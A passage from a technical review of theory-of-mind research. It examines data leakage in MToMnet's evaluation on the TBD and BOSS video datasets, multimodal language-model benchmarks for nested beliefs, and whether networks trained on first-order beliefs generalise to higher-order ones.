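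Another recent approach tries to avoid using belief labels. The network proposes several possible mental states for a person, and training rewards the ones that are plausible in themselves and make the person's observed actions likely. In the apple scene, the network would look for the beliefs that best explain why the woman hides the apple at that moment and doesn't look towards the door. "She thinks he has left" explains both. Training would then favour a second-order belief because it helps predict what she does, rather than because it matches an annotator's label. However, the method can't distinguish between beliefs that would lead to the same behaviour, and many second-order beliefs never affect what anyone does on camera.

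## Do the scores on video datasets show that the representations generalise?

MToMnet's average score of 0.488 on TBD measures how well it labels the clips in one test set. Whether the score indicates similar performance on other clips depends on how much the test clips differ from the training clips. If the apple video is in the training set, a test clip can be new in four ways, and each leaves a network with different ways to label it correctly without tracking anybody's beliefs.

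| What is new | Example of a test clip | What could still help a network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the moment | Another five frames of the apple video | Recognising the video and what was happening at about that time |
| The video | The same couple hiding a letter in the same room | The couple's habits and clothes, and the layout of the room |
| The people | A different couple in the same room | The room, the objects and the type of scene |
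| The setting | A different task in an unfamiliar room | Only what holds across settings |

People and settings can vary separately, so a full test would need both new people and new settings. The published results on TBD and BOSS cover new moments and, in some cases, new videos, but none of the tests is known to have used people or settings that were absent from training.

### Familiar videos in the TBD test set

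Fan and colleagues tested their model on 26 whole videos that they had kept out of training. They don't mention keeping any participants or scenarios out. Twelve people appear in the 88 videos, two per video, so each person appears in about 15 videos on average. Unless the researchers deliberately separated participants, nearly everyone in the test videos would also appear in the training videos.

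The video names suggest that the 2021 test used new videos from recording sessions that also appeared in training. The data-loading code that the University of Stuttgart published for MToMnet includes a disabled section listing 26 videos, apparently the 2021 test set. One of them is "test_94342_24". Elsewhere the code mentions "test_94342_23", which is not on the list. Videos with such similar names probably come from the same session.

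MToMnet's test is easier. The code divides the data in three steps:

1. It collects the five-frame clips from all the video files into one list.
2. It shuffles the list.
3. It assigns the first 60% of the clips to training, the next 20% to validation and the rest to testing.

The code does not keep clips from the same video together. Bortoletto and colleagues' published label counts fit this procedure, since they cover 4,082 training clips and 1,361 test clips, almost exactly three to one. MToMnet's TBD scores therefore measure how well it labels new moments from videos it was trained on.

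This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches a model during training. The counts imply about 6,800 clips, or 77 per video if they come from all 88. On average, a video would contribute about 46 clips to training and 15 to testing. Most test clips have a neighbouring clip on each side in the video. The chance that at least one of these two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

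Neighbouring clips can look almost the same. Suppose a training clip shows the woman reaching behind her laptop, with the label "update" for the man's belief. A test clip from a moment later has the same furniture, clothes and lighting, and nearly the same poses. A network could label the test clip correctly from this resemblance, without using the man's line of sight.

Some test clips may show the same change in belief as a training clip. Fan and colleagues count 1,226 "update" labels for m1 in the whole dataset, but MToMnet's training and test clips contain 2,907, even without the validation clips. The simplest explanation is that one change often falls within several overlapping clips, which the shuffle then splits across the three sets. However, the counts also differ in that the 11 "disappear" labels for m1 are missing from MToMnet's training and test clips.

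A cruder kind of leakage is also possible. The code reshuffles the clips each time it builds a training, validation or test set, so the sets are separate only if the random-number generator starts from the same state each time. In the instructions published with the code, the University of Stuttgart warns users to test with the same random seed (the number that fixes the shuffle) as in training, because leakage is otherwise likely. With a different seed, about 60% of the test clips would be exact copies of training clips. Following the instructions prevents this, but neighbouring clips from the same video can still end up in different sets.

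It is hard to say how much the leakage raised MToMnet's scores. The network is small, which limits how much it can memorise, and its average of 0.488 is far from perfect, so it clearly didn't just look up the answers. But even partial leakage could matter. Bortoletto and colleagues don't report two checks that would help. The first is a program that gives each test clip the label of the most similar-looking training clip. If that program scored close to 0.488, the test would be weak evidence that the network represents beliefs. The second, better check is to split the data by video and train the network again, which should take only a small change because the code already records which video each clip comes from.

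MToMnet's score of 0.488 can't be compared directly with the 2021 model's 0.375. The 2021 model was tested on new videos, while MToMnet was tested on new moments from videos it had been trained on. MToMnet's test set also had a far smaller share of "null" labels. Bortoletto and colleagues reprinted the 2021 scores and did not run the older model on their own test clips. MToMnet may well be the better model, but showing this would require testing both on the same clips, from videos that neither was trained on.

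Comparisons between versions of MToMnet are safer, because they all have the same kind of split. Their results could still change on new videos, because a link between the two modules gives each more information about the scene, and some of that information could help the network recognise a familiar video.

### False beliefs that need no change

The false-belief results seem to offer more direct evidence, because a system can't predict false beliefs correctly by assuming that everyone knows the facts. Bortoletto and colleagues checked how often MToMnet's predictions matched the test labels that annotators had marked as false beliefs. They had not trained the network to recognise false beliefs.

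| | First-order false beliefs | Second-order false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Test labels | 103 | 24 |
| Of these, "null" | 100 | 24 |
| Accuracy of always answering "null" | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MToMnet, unlinked | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| MToMnet, re-ranking | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| MToMnet, common ground | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Every second-order label is "null" (4 for m12 and 20 for m21), so a program that always answered "null" would score higher than every version of MToMnet. The network's only possible mistake on these clips is to report a change that didn't happen. A score of 0.91 therefore shows that it usually avoids this mistake, but not that it can tell a false second-order belief from a true one when neither has changed.

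Bortoletto and colleagues recognise part of this. They note that second-order false beliefs are generally harder than first-order ones but are easier on TBD, which they attribute to the labels. They also mark the difference between the unlinked network (0.90) and the common-ground one (0.91) as statistically significant. With 24 labels, that difference equals about a quarter of one correct answer.

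The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. If a network labelled 22 of 24 independent cases correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.98. The 24 cases are probably not independent, because only 13 of the TBD videos contain second-order false beliefs, and one false belief can last for many frames. The labels may therefore represent only a handful of separate false beliefs, some of which probably also appear in the training clips.

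First-order false beliefs are a better test because the label bias favours the wrong answer. In the training set, "update" is the most common label for both people's own beliefs, at 53% for m1 and 63% for m2, so a network that has learned this pattern will tend to answer "update" when an object moves. The right answer for somebody who missed the move is "null". The common-ground version gets these cases right much more often than the unlinked one, with an accuracy of 0.75 compared with 0.49.

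This is the most encouraging result on TBD, but it may have little to do with false beliefs. As the previous section showed, the unlinked network, re-ranking and the cross-attention version of implicit communication each do badly on one person's first-order beliefs. They are the only versions with a first-order score below 0.4 for either person. They also do badly on first-order false beliefs, with accuracies of 0.49, 0.35 and 0.43, while the other seven versions score between 0.72 and 0.78. So a network seems to do reasonably well on false-belief clips whenever both of its modules work, whatever kind of link it has.

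Another reason for re-ranking's score of 0.35 is that it pushes towards agreement, which is a handicap when one person sees an object move and the other doesn't.

Accuracy on false beliefs also has to be judged alongside accuracy on true ones. A network could improve on the 103 first-order labels by answering "null" more often, but it would then miss real updates. A fairer measure would pair each false-belief clip with a similar clip in which the person does see the object move, and count the pair as correct only if the network labels both clips correctly. The program that always answers "null" would then score close to zero.

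Bortoletto and colleagues write in their introduction that MToMnet predicts changes in false beliefs more accurately than earlier approaches, but the false-belief results they report compare only versions of MToMnet with each other. The known results for the 2021 model on second-order beliefs are also weak. In the supplementary material, Fan and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.61 for "null" in both m12 and m21, compared with 0.95 for m2 and 0.5 for guessing.

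### Reading a partner's mind across two tables

For *BOSS*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2022) filmed ten pairs of people, five of friends and five of strangers, who had to cooperate without speaking. The two people stand at separate tables. The first person receives a task, such as circling the words on a magazine's cover, and finds the relevant object on their own table. They then have to get their partner to pick the right tool, here a marker, from the other table. There are 15 context objects, including the magazine, a nail, a lemon and a bottle of wine, and each goes with two or three of the possible tools. If the partner picks the wrong tool, the first person signals the mistake and they try again.

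In every frame, a model must choose one of 27 labels for the object each person has in mind. Duan and colleagues list only 26 objects, so the remaining label probably means that the person has no object in mind.

The labels are unusually direct because they are based on what the participants themselves said. In TBD, annotators had to infer each belief from what they could see. Here, both participants wore noise-cancelling headphones playing white noise and named an object aloud whenever the one they had in mind changed. Annotators then used the recordings and the video to label each frame. The timing is slightly off because people take a moment to speak.

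However, BOSS has no labels for second-order beliefs or common ground. If the partner reaches for scissors when the task needs a marker, the labels can record that one person is thinking of a marker and the other of scissors. They don't record whether the first person has realised that their partner is thinking of scissors, which would be a second-order belief. The task does involve social reasoning, because the partner's choice depends on a guess about what the other person wants, but a high score can't show that a model represents second-order beliefs or common ground.

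The test videos show people and settings that also appear in the training videos. Duan and colleagues randomly divided the 300 videos filmed from outside the scene into 180 for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing. On average, the training set would contain 18 videos of each pair of people and 12 of each context object. If the videos are evenly spread, there are two for every combination of pair and context object. For a test video of one pair with a lemon, there is then about a 60% chance that the training set includes the same pair's other lemon video.

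Duan and colleagues also compared results on friends and strangers, which is the closest they come to a test across different people. Three of their four models were more accurate on friends, by at most 5.45 percentage points, and the fourth was slightly more accurate on strangers. Duan and colleagues conclude that social relationships affect how well models predict beliefs, but 30 test videos of each kind, with five pairs in each group, are weak evidence for that. The random split also makes it likely that every pair appeared in training, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would do on new people.

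### From 24% to 73%

Duan and colleagues tested four neural networks that all process each frame with the same type of CNN. The plain CNN treats every frame separately. The others add a layer that combines information over time: a convolution over five neighbouring steps, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or an LSTM. Duan and colleagues trained each network for five epochs, or passes through the training data. Bortoletto and colleagues later trained the same four for 300 epochs, the same number they used for MToMnet. The accuracies below are for networks given all the available inputs.

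| Method | Five epochs (2022) | 300 epochs (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| CNN | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| CNN with convolution over time | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| CNN with GRU | 15.2% | 52.7% |
| CNN with LSTM | 14.0% | 61.1% |
| MToMnet, one module | – | 61% |
| MToMnet, two unlinked modules | – | 65.3% |
| MToMnet, common ground | – | 72.9% |

Most of the progress came from longer training. The best accuracy rose by about 49 percentage points between the two papers, and the retrained LSTM scored 37 points above the best 2022 result. The 2022 scores therefore reflected short training more than the difficulty of the task.

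Longer training also reversed the order of the four networks. In 2022 the two recurrent networks did worst, and Duan and colleagues suggested that the videos varied too much in length for them, so that information from earlier frames mostly added noise. After 300 epochs the recurrent networks did best. Information from earlier frames is evidently useful on BOSS, but the recurrent networks needed longer to learn to use it.

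MToMnet's remaining lead of about 12 points over the LSTM is large enough to take seriously. Having a separate module for each person accounts for some of it, since the version with one module does no better than the LSTM. Linking the modules through the common-ground vector adds another 7.6 points over the unlinked network. But two versions that instead combine the lists by attention score only 30% and 32%, less than half the accuracy of the unlinked network. Exchanging information between the modules therefore does not seem to be enough by itself to improve accuracy.

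Random guessing among 27 labels is also too weak a baseline for judging an accuracy of 73%. A program that could recognise the context object in a task, but nothing about what the two people were doing, would have only two or three candidates for the right tool and would guess correctly between a third and half of the time. Duan and colleagues tried to measure the value of the context objects by masking them in the training videos, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.83 points. However, they left the objects visible in the test videos, so some of the drop may have come from the mismatch between training and testing.

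### What the networks rely on

Bortoletto and colleagues then trained the common-ground version of MToMnet on different combinations of inputs. The context matrix in the table below lists how often people in the training set chose each tool for each context object.

| Inputs | Accuracy on BOSS |
|---|---|
| Video frames | 0.480 |
| Frames and gaze | 0.462 |
| Frames and pose | 0.455 |
| Frames, gaze and pose | 0.478 |
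| Frames and context matrix | 0.457 |
| Frames and object boxes | 0.736 |
| Frames, context matrix and object boxes | 0.736 |
| Everything | 0.729 |

The boxes that mark the objects' positions raise accuracy by 0.256. Once the network has them, adding gaze, pose and the context matrix lowers accuracy very slightly. Gaze and pose don't help without the boxes either. So the best result on BOSS comes from a network that receives no separate information about gaze or pose.

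The boxes help partly because of their format. Duan and colleagues describe this input as a table with one row for each of the 27 labels, in the same order as the labels. Each row contains the object's position if it is in view and zeros if it is not. The input is therefore close to a list of the possible answers. The boxes may also reveal the answer over time, because an object moves when somebody picks it up. A network could correctly predict that the partner was thinking of a marker by following the marker as it left the table, without tracking the partner's mental state.

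The 2022 results are similar. Compared with frames alone, adding boxes raised accuracy by an average of 5.18 points across the four networks, while adding gaze lowered it by 2.19 and adding pose by 1.49. The networks were trained for only five epochs, so these figures would be weak evidence by themselves. They are stronger evidence now that a better network, trained for much longer, shows the same pattern.

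MToMnet may still use information about the people. The frames show both participants' bodies, so the network could detect a pointing arm directly from the image, in which case separate pose data would add little. Training a network on the boxes alone, or on video with the people removed, would show how much of the accuracy depends on the objects, but neither paper includes such an experiment.

The gaze data are also unreliable. Duan and colleagues used a program to estimate gaze from the images, and the published videos have blurred faces for privacy. When Bortoletto and colleagues found problems in the data, they could correct the boxes but not the gaze, because no program can estimate gaze from a blurred face. BOSS therefore can't show whether accurate gaze data would help. The blurring does help the benchmark in one way, because the participants said the answers aloud and a network that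 could see their mouths clearly might have learned to read their lips.

Correcting the boxes raised the scores of the three versions of MToMnet that use them from 0.530–0.539 to 0.729–0.736. Bortoletto and colleagues name YOLOv5 as the object detector used for the correction, but the University of Stuttgart's *BOSS* (2025), a note that accompanies the code, names YOLOv8.

Bortoletto and colleagues write that MToMnet beats the 2022 networks even with the original boxes, and that the 2022 networks gain nothing from the new ones. These claims are hard to reconcile with the scores they report. If the LSTM gains nothing from the new boxes, it should also score about 0.611 with the original ones, well above MToMnet's 0.539. So either the LSTM benefits from the corrected boxes or MToMnet's lead depends on them.

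On TBD, the choice of inputs matters much less. A network that received the outside video, gaze and pose scored 0.487, almost the same as the 0.488 it scored with all inputs. The lowest score came from combining the outside video with the view from the participants' glasses, but it was only 0.039 below the score with all inputs. The outside video alone did no worse, so adding the glasses view brought no benefit. This is odd, because the glasses show what was in front of each person, which should be excellent evidence about who saw the apple move. But the average score varies by about 0.02 between training runs, so small differences between these networks may be due to chance.

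The leakage makes the TBD result especially hard to interpret. If a network can recognise a familiar scene from the outside camera, information about gaze and what each person could see is less useful. The same information might matter a great deal on new videos, where the network would not have seen a similar clip in training. TBD would be a good dataset for testing this, because it has precise eye tracking for one of the two people, while BOSS has only estimates of gaze.

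### New people, new scenes and a belief that changes

Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional LSTM, with no special mechanism for theory of mind, on a theory-of-mind test called Standoff. Its simulated tasks are based on experiments in which animals compete for food and benefit from taking account of what a rival has seen. The network was highly accurate after training on the full variety of tasks, but had difficulty generalising from narrower subsets. Testing it only after the full training would have made it look much more capable than it was.

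Researchers could run some of the missing tests on the existing video datasets. For TBD, they could keep all the clips from a video on the same side of the split between training and test data. A stricter test would hold out every video in which a particular person appears. For BOSS, they could train on nine pairs of people and test on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested every pair. New context objects would be harder to test, because a network that chooses from a fixed list of labels can't learn to name an object that never appears in training. The network could instead point to one of the objects in view.

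None of these splits would help with TBD's second-order false beliefs, because their labels would all still be "null". A real test requires new recordings in which people form new false beliefs about each other, as well as fail to revise old ones. In one scene, Ben from the earlier example could point out some keys to Anna and wrongly think she has seen them, because he can't tell from where he is standing that a vase blocks her view.

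That scene could be part of a set of four:

| Scene | Anna's belief about the keys | Ben's belief about Anna's mind | Is Ben right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the keys and he sees her do it | Occur | Occur | Yes |
| The vase blocks her view and he can't tell | Null | Occur | No |
| She sees the keys while his back is turned | Occur | Null | No |
| She never looks, and he can see that | Null | Null | Yes |

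A network that always answered "null" for Ben's belief about Anna's mind would be right in two of the four scenes, and so would one that always answered "occur". A network that copied the label for Anna's own belief would also get two right, because it would be wrong whenever Ben is mistaken. To get all four right, a network has to use what Ben could see of Anna and ignore what only the camera or Anna could see. The test should give credit for a set only when all four answers are right, so that a bias towards one label doesn't raise the score.

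The correct labels could come from the participants, as in BOSS. Ben could press a button whenever he thought Anna had noticed something, which would avoid the lip-reading problem, and annotators wouldn't have to guess. Each set would need many different pairs of people, rooms and objects, with some of each appearing only in the test. Researchers should then measure success by scene rather than by frame, because a hundred frames of Ben making one mistake are evidence about only that mistake.

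## How well do multimodal language models answer questions about nested beliefs in video?

Researchers can ask a multimodal language model in ordinary words where the woman thinks her partner thinks the apple is, whereas MToMnet can only choose among the labels in its training data. The multimodal model converts video frames into lists of numbers, processes them together with the words of the question, and writes an answer or picks one from a list. Researchers can test it without first training it on part of the dataset, which avoids the problem of near-identical training and test clips.

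Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) review 26 tests of theory of mind in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* and describe a progression from short written stories to more deeply nested beliefs, and then to scenes that combine several kinds of input. Tests that rely only on visual information still get much less attention than text tests, according to *Video-Only ToM*, a 2026 conference paper. Even the grid-world videos in GridToM, from *Evaluating and Enhancing ToM in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), come with text about each character's perspective.

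### The camera wearer's own beliefs

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) tested first-order beliefs, so its results are a useful baseline. Its clips come from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of everyday activities. A model receives part of a clip and picks which of four statements the camera wearer most likely believes at that moment. In one clip, the wearer has already checked a lawn mower's oil tank, so a model that takes this into account can rule out the belief that the oil is low.

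People chose the correct belief 70% of the time, while the best models did so just over 50% of the time. The models did much better on questions about the wearer's goals. Most models scored above 80% on these, and people scored close to 90%. The human figures come from only four people, who answered part of the test.

Real video doesn't come with a record of what people believe, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to produce the correct answers. It read a written narration of each clip, including what the camera wearer did next, and stated the belief that led to those actions. The researchers then checked the questions by hand. The wrong answers are beliefs that would have led to other plausible actions, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts what someone is about to do.

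Li and colleagues also removed questions that GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 3.1 405B could reliably answer without the clip. This sensibly guards against guessing, but it leaves the questions that these two models guess wrong. The same two models got the best scores of any model on beliefs, so the filter may have exaggerated the gap between models and people.

### Beliefs about goals and feelings

In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a household simulator to generate 225 interactions between two characters, with 900 questions about them. Video shows part of each interaction and text gives the rest as dialogue or description, so a model has to combine the two. A third of the questions are about where a character believes an object is. Another third are about whether one character is helping the other, hindering them or neither.

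The remaining 300 questions are about what one character thinks another wants. In one example, the text describes David putting a book on a desk, and the video shows Sarah moving it to the coffee table. The model must choose the most likely explanation:

- Sarah thought the book was already where David wanted it, and moved it to help him.
- She thought he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to hinder him.
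- She thought he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to help him.

The last answer is correct, but it is also the only one that makes sense by itself, so a model that knows where Sarah put the book can choose that answer without considering what she saw David do. Sarah's belief is also about what David wants rather than what he believes, so it isn't strictly a second-order belief.

*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It uses 258 videos, mostly short dramas and clips from films and television, averaging 6.1 minutes. In one, a man in a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver, and a woman who takes him for a robber sprays him. The question is what he believes she thinks of him before she uses the spray. The correct answer is that he believes she sees him as an ordinary shopper and feels neutral towards him. This is a false second-order belief about how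 he appears to her. The five minds can't store it because they contain only beliefs about objects.

Most of AffToM's nested questions ask about both a belief and a feeling. One asks what a man's sister believes his girlfriend thinks and feels about a low-cost wedding. If a model picks the wrong option, we can't tell from its score whether it got the belief, the feeling or both wrong. Some questions also add another person to the chain of beliefs, which can be up to three levels deep.

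In *MeetingToM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine meetings of several people, where clues to a person's beliefs are spread across speech and behaviour. They argue that earlier video tests focus on overt signals that anyone can check and have limited coverage of hidden social states and group dynamics.

The next table compares people and general-purpose models on beliefs in EgoToM and on the questions about other people's minds in MuMA-ToM and AffToM.

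| Test | What the questions are about | People | Best general model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoToM | The wearer's belief about the world | 70% | Just over 50% (GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, reading narrations) | 25% |
| MuMA-ToM | A character's belief about another's goal | 87.1% | 46.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 33% |
| AffToM | A character's belief about another's beliefs and feelings | 84.55% | 52.05% (GPT-5.5), or 56.95% with subtitles | 25% |

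The EgoToM and MuMA-ToM scores come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The AffToM result is from 2026 and is stronger evidence, although models newer than GPT-5.5 are already available.

None of these three tests covers common ground. It would be easy to test with language models, because they can be asked about it directly, for example whether the man could mention the apple's hiding place to the woman without surprising her. Meetings would be good material for such a test, because people announce some things to the whole room and mention others only in private.

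### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

A model can get one of these questions wrong because it missed something in the video or because it drew the wrong conclusion despite having all the facts. Shi and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving GPT-4o a correct list of the characters' actions. Its overall score on MuMA-ToM rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, closing about 6% of the gap to the human score of 93.5%.

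When Shi and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract actions from the video, only 54.4% of the actions were correct, partly because objects were small or hidden by a character's body. Using the accompanying text to fill the gaps raised this to 86.6%. Improving perception alone made little difference to the models' answers because their reasoning was also weak.

The reasoning failures had a clear pattern. Most models could work out what a character believed if the question assumed that she was trying to help, but they struggled when it assumed that she was trying to hinder. Shi and colleagues got around this by turning the problem around, with a method called inverse planning. They asked GPT-4o how likely each action or remark would be under each explanation, and then combined the answers:

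P(explanation | behaviour) ∝ P(explanation) × the product over *t* of P(action or remark *t* | what came before, explanation)

Suppose Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin to look for it in the cabinet. If she would say this with probability 0.05 when she wants to help and 0.60 when she wants to hinder, and the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is hindering him is 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%. This method scored 76.6%. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to language models being much better at producing lies than at recognising them.

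The researchers based the method on the interactive POMDP described earlier, but it doesn't explicitly estimate what one character believes about another's belief. They considered that too difficult, so they instead gave GPT-4o the history of what both characters had done and said.

EgoToM compares how models perform with video frames and with written narrations of the same clips. When models received only the final moment, a few frames were more useful than a line or two of text. In one clip, for instance, the text left out that the camera wearer was reaching for scissors. When models received longer stretches, they improved much more with text than with video. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble combining information from several frames. However, each video model received the same number of frames regardless of the clip's length, so the frames were further apart in longer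 clips.

Hu and colleagues gave models 64 evenly spaced frames per video, or about one every 5.7 seconds for a video of average length. A one-second glance would fall between two frames more than four times out of five. These gaps matter for nested beliefs because, in the apple scene, such a glance would determine whether the hiding place was common ground.

The frames don't contain sound either, so a model without subtitles gets none of the drama's dialogue. Adding subtitles raised GPT-5.5's score on the nested questions by 4.9 percentage points, but the score was still about 28 points below people's. Subtitles don't describe what happens on screen, so this comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from seeing and how much from reasoning.

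Hu and colleagues examined two Qwen models' explanations for their wrong answers. On questions about what a character thought before some event, the most common reasoning error was to use information from after it. In the balaclava video, one model's explanation was that the man must believe the woman feels threatened because she later sprays him. The model attributes to a character what it learned from the rest of the video, which resembles the reality bias of three-year-olds. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the scores are consistent with this error. When the models got only one of two paired questions right, it was more often the one about the later moment than the one about the earlier moment.

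Training can reduce these errors, at least on similar questions. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 20,000 questions from the same question-generating system, and its score on the nested questions rose from 37.22% to 50.60%, close to GPT-5.5's. A version rewarded only for correct answers in the right format reached 47.35%, so most of the gain came without any special reward for adopting the right character's viewpoint or supporting claims about mental states. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect familiarity with how the system writes questions. But the trained model also improved from 43.75% to 50.25% on Hi-ToM, a separate test with written stories, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

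### Limiting each person's evidence

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, tackle reality bias directly. Their method, PIP-ToM, starts with a written list of events that combines the text with the actions in the video. It has four steps:

1. **Build a separate store for each person.** An event enters a person's store only if they saw it, heard it or did it themselves. Each entry also records its source. If Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, his store contains the fact that she said so, but not that the carrot is there.
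2. **Turn each possible answer into a structured claim.** The claim specifies whose mind it is about, the type of mental state, the object and the content.
3. **Compare the claim with the evidence.** This produces a factor above 1 if the person's evidence supports the claim and below 1 if it contradicts it. The factor is exactly 1 if the evidence is missing or irrelevant.
4. **Adjust the scores.** The factor changes a score from AutoToM, an existing program that automates inverse planning, and the method chooses the answer with the best total.

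The adjustment is simple:

adjusted score = min(1, base score × factor)

In the version of the apple scene in which the man really leaves the room, the base program has read the whole list of events, so it might give a score of 0.7 to "he thinks it is behind the laptop" and 0.5 to "he thinks it is in the backpack". The man's store records that the apple was in the backpack but not that it was moved. If the method multiplies the scores by factors of 0.5 and 1.6, they become 0.35 and 0.80. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.30 and 0.70, so the method correctly answers that he thinks the apple is in the backpack.

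The results on MuMA-ToM below are percentages. "Direct" means that the model simply received the story and the question.

| Method | Belief about an object | Helping or hindering | Belief about another's goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 85.33 | 57.00 | 48.33 | 63.55 |
| GPT-4o, AutoToM | 88.33 | 77.00 | 79.00 | 81.44 |
| GPT-4o, PIP-ToM | 96.67 | 84.33 | 96.67 | 92.56 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 89.67 | 84.67 | 82.00 | 85.45 |
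| GPT-5.4, PIP-ToM | 98.00 | 89.00 | 96.67 | 94.56 |
| People | 98.90 | 94.40 | 87.10 | 93.47 |

PIP-ToM raised GPT-4o's average by 29 points over direct prompting, but AutoToM alone accounts for about 18 of those points. The gain with GPT-5.4 was only 9 points, because GPT-5.4 reasoned much better without help. With direct prompting, it beat GPT-4o by 22 points, although both models read text. Better reasoning has therefore closed much of the gap that Shi and colleagues found in 2024.

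Restricting each person's evidence contributed less to these scores than the name "perspective-bounded evidence calibration" suggests. When Liao and colleagues let PIP-ToM use the full list of events for everybody, GPT-4o still averaged 89.45%. When they kept the separate evidence stores but removed the matching of evidence to claims, it averaged 80.28%, no better than AutoToM. With a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the stores raised the score on beliefs about goals from 82.00% to 84.67%. Most MuMA-ToM questions don't seem to depend heavily on somebody having missed an event.

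Liao and colleagues therefore built a better test of that ability. They adapted 50 written scenarios in which a character sees an object in one place and somebody then moves it to one of two others, either in front of the character or out of sight. This gives four versions of each scenario. A model that always names the real location is right in two of them, so Liao and colleagues also counted how often a method got all four right:

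| Method, using GPT-4o | Correct beliefs | All four versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 57% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM without separate stores | 61% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 98.5% | 96% |

Nearly all of the improvement here comes from the separate stores. Without them, the method got 78 of the 100 questions about unseen moves wrong, each time giving the object's real location. This is the clearest evidence of reality bias in any of these studies, and visual errors can't explain it because the input was text. But the questions concern first-order beliefs, and GPT-4o is an old model, so GPT-5.4 might do much better without the stores.

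The 2026 scores near 96% on MuMA-ToM also need careful interpretation. Liao and colleagues' 96.67% is for particular types of question. Their highest overall score is 95.22%, from GPT-5.4 with slightly stronger factors. None of these results used raw video as input. PIP-ToM scored above people on beliefs about goals, but it read a list of events while the people had to watch the video.

A model given a list of events also doesn't have to work out who noticed what, which takes both perception and reasoning. If the list for the apple scene included "he watches without her noticing", the hardest part would already be done. PIP-ToM uses information supplied with the events, such as source tags, to determine what enters each store. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how well it handles errors in this input.

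For nested questions, PIP-ToM asks a language model whether a character could observe each event, and tells it that people can observe everything in the room they are in. This rule holds in many written stories but not in real rooms. In the apple scene, the rule would imply that the woman knows her partner is watching from the door, so the method would get her second-order belief wrong.

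## Does learning first-order beliefs give a network second-order ones?

MToMnet learned second-order beliefs from clips that annotators had labelled with them, and the language models in the previous section were trained on huge amounts of text about people misjudging each other. Neither case can show whether a network needs separate training on second-order beliefs or can infer them after learning only where each person thinks an object is. Wang and Wang tested this in 2025 by training a network called ToMNN from scratch, using only first-order questions about written stories. It then did far better than chance on second- and third-order questions.

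Beating chance on nested questions is weak evidence of nested reasoning if the questions can easily be answered without it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., October 2026) showed that this is true of most of the hardest questions in three well-known tests. The paper did not check ToMNN's questions, but its method applies to those too.

### A network that has seen only first-order questions

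ToMNN has the same kind of architecture as a large language model, but it has only about 370 million parameters and was trained only on its stories. In each story, people enter a room that contains one object and three or four containers. Before leaving, each person puts the object in a container while anyone still in the room watches. Nobody comes back. A first-order question asks where Oliver thinks the object is, and the answer is where he put it. A second-order question asks where Oliver thinks that Jack thinks it is. If Oliver saw Jack leave, the answer is where Jack put it. Otherwise, the answer key lists the place where Oliver himself thinks it is.

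If nested questions came with longer stories, a drop in accuracy could be due to length rather than nesting. Wang and Wang avoid this by turning each story into a graph, with a point for each person and an arrow from each person to everyone they saw leave. The numbers of people, arrows and containers determine the story's complexity. Within each of the 12 combinations of these numbers, the network gets first-, second- and third-order questions about equally complex stories. Each combination has more than a million training examples and 120 arrangements of the arrows, eight of which Wang and Wang kept out of training.

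With three containers, where chance is 33.3%, ToMNN scored:

| People | Arrows | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7% | 69.3% |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0% | 64.1% |
| 5 | 8 | 62.3% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9% | 57.4% |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8% | 45.7% |

First-order accuracy was 94% or higher in all six settings. Adding people or arrows generally lowered the second-order score. Adding a fourth container reduced the chance score to 25% but made almost no difference to the second-order score.

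Wang and Wang also varied the size of the network. Shrinking it to 80 million parameters did not significantly reduce accuracy. Enlarging it improved accuracy up to about a billion parameters, where accuracy levelled off above 80% for both second- and third-order questions.

They conclude that a network can progress from first-order to higher-order beliefs without world knowledge or explicit reasoning, and they see a resemblance to human development. Accuracy fell by 15 to 42 percentage points between first and second order but by only 2 to 12 points between second and third. This fits the view that thinking about beliefs about beliefs is a new ability and that further levels only extend it.

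### Counting events instead of names

You et al. start from the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. Suppose Amy puts the cake in the fridge, then moves it to the oven, then to the cupboard and finally to a basket. In one version, all four stay in the kitchen and watch together. In the other, Dan leaves after the first move, Carol after the second and Ben after the third, each in full view of those who remain.

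| Chain of beliefs | If everyone stays | If they leave one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | Basket (move 4) | Basket (move 4) |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | Basket (move 4) | Cupboard (move 3) |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | Basket (move 4) | Oven (move 2) |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | Basket (move 4) | Fridge (move 1) |

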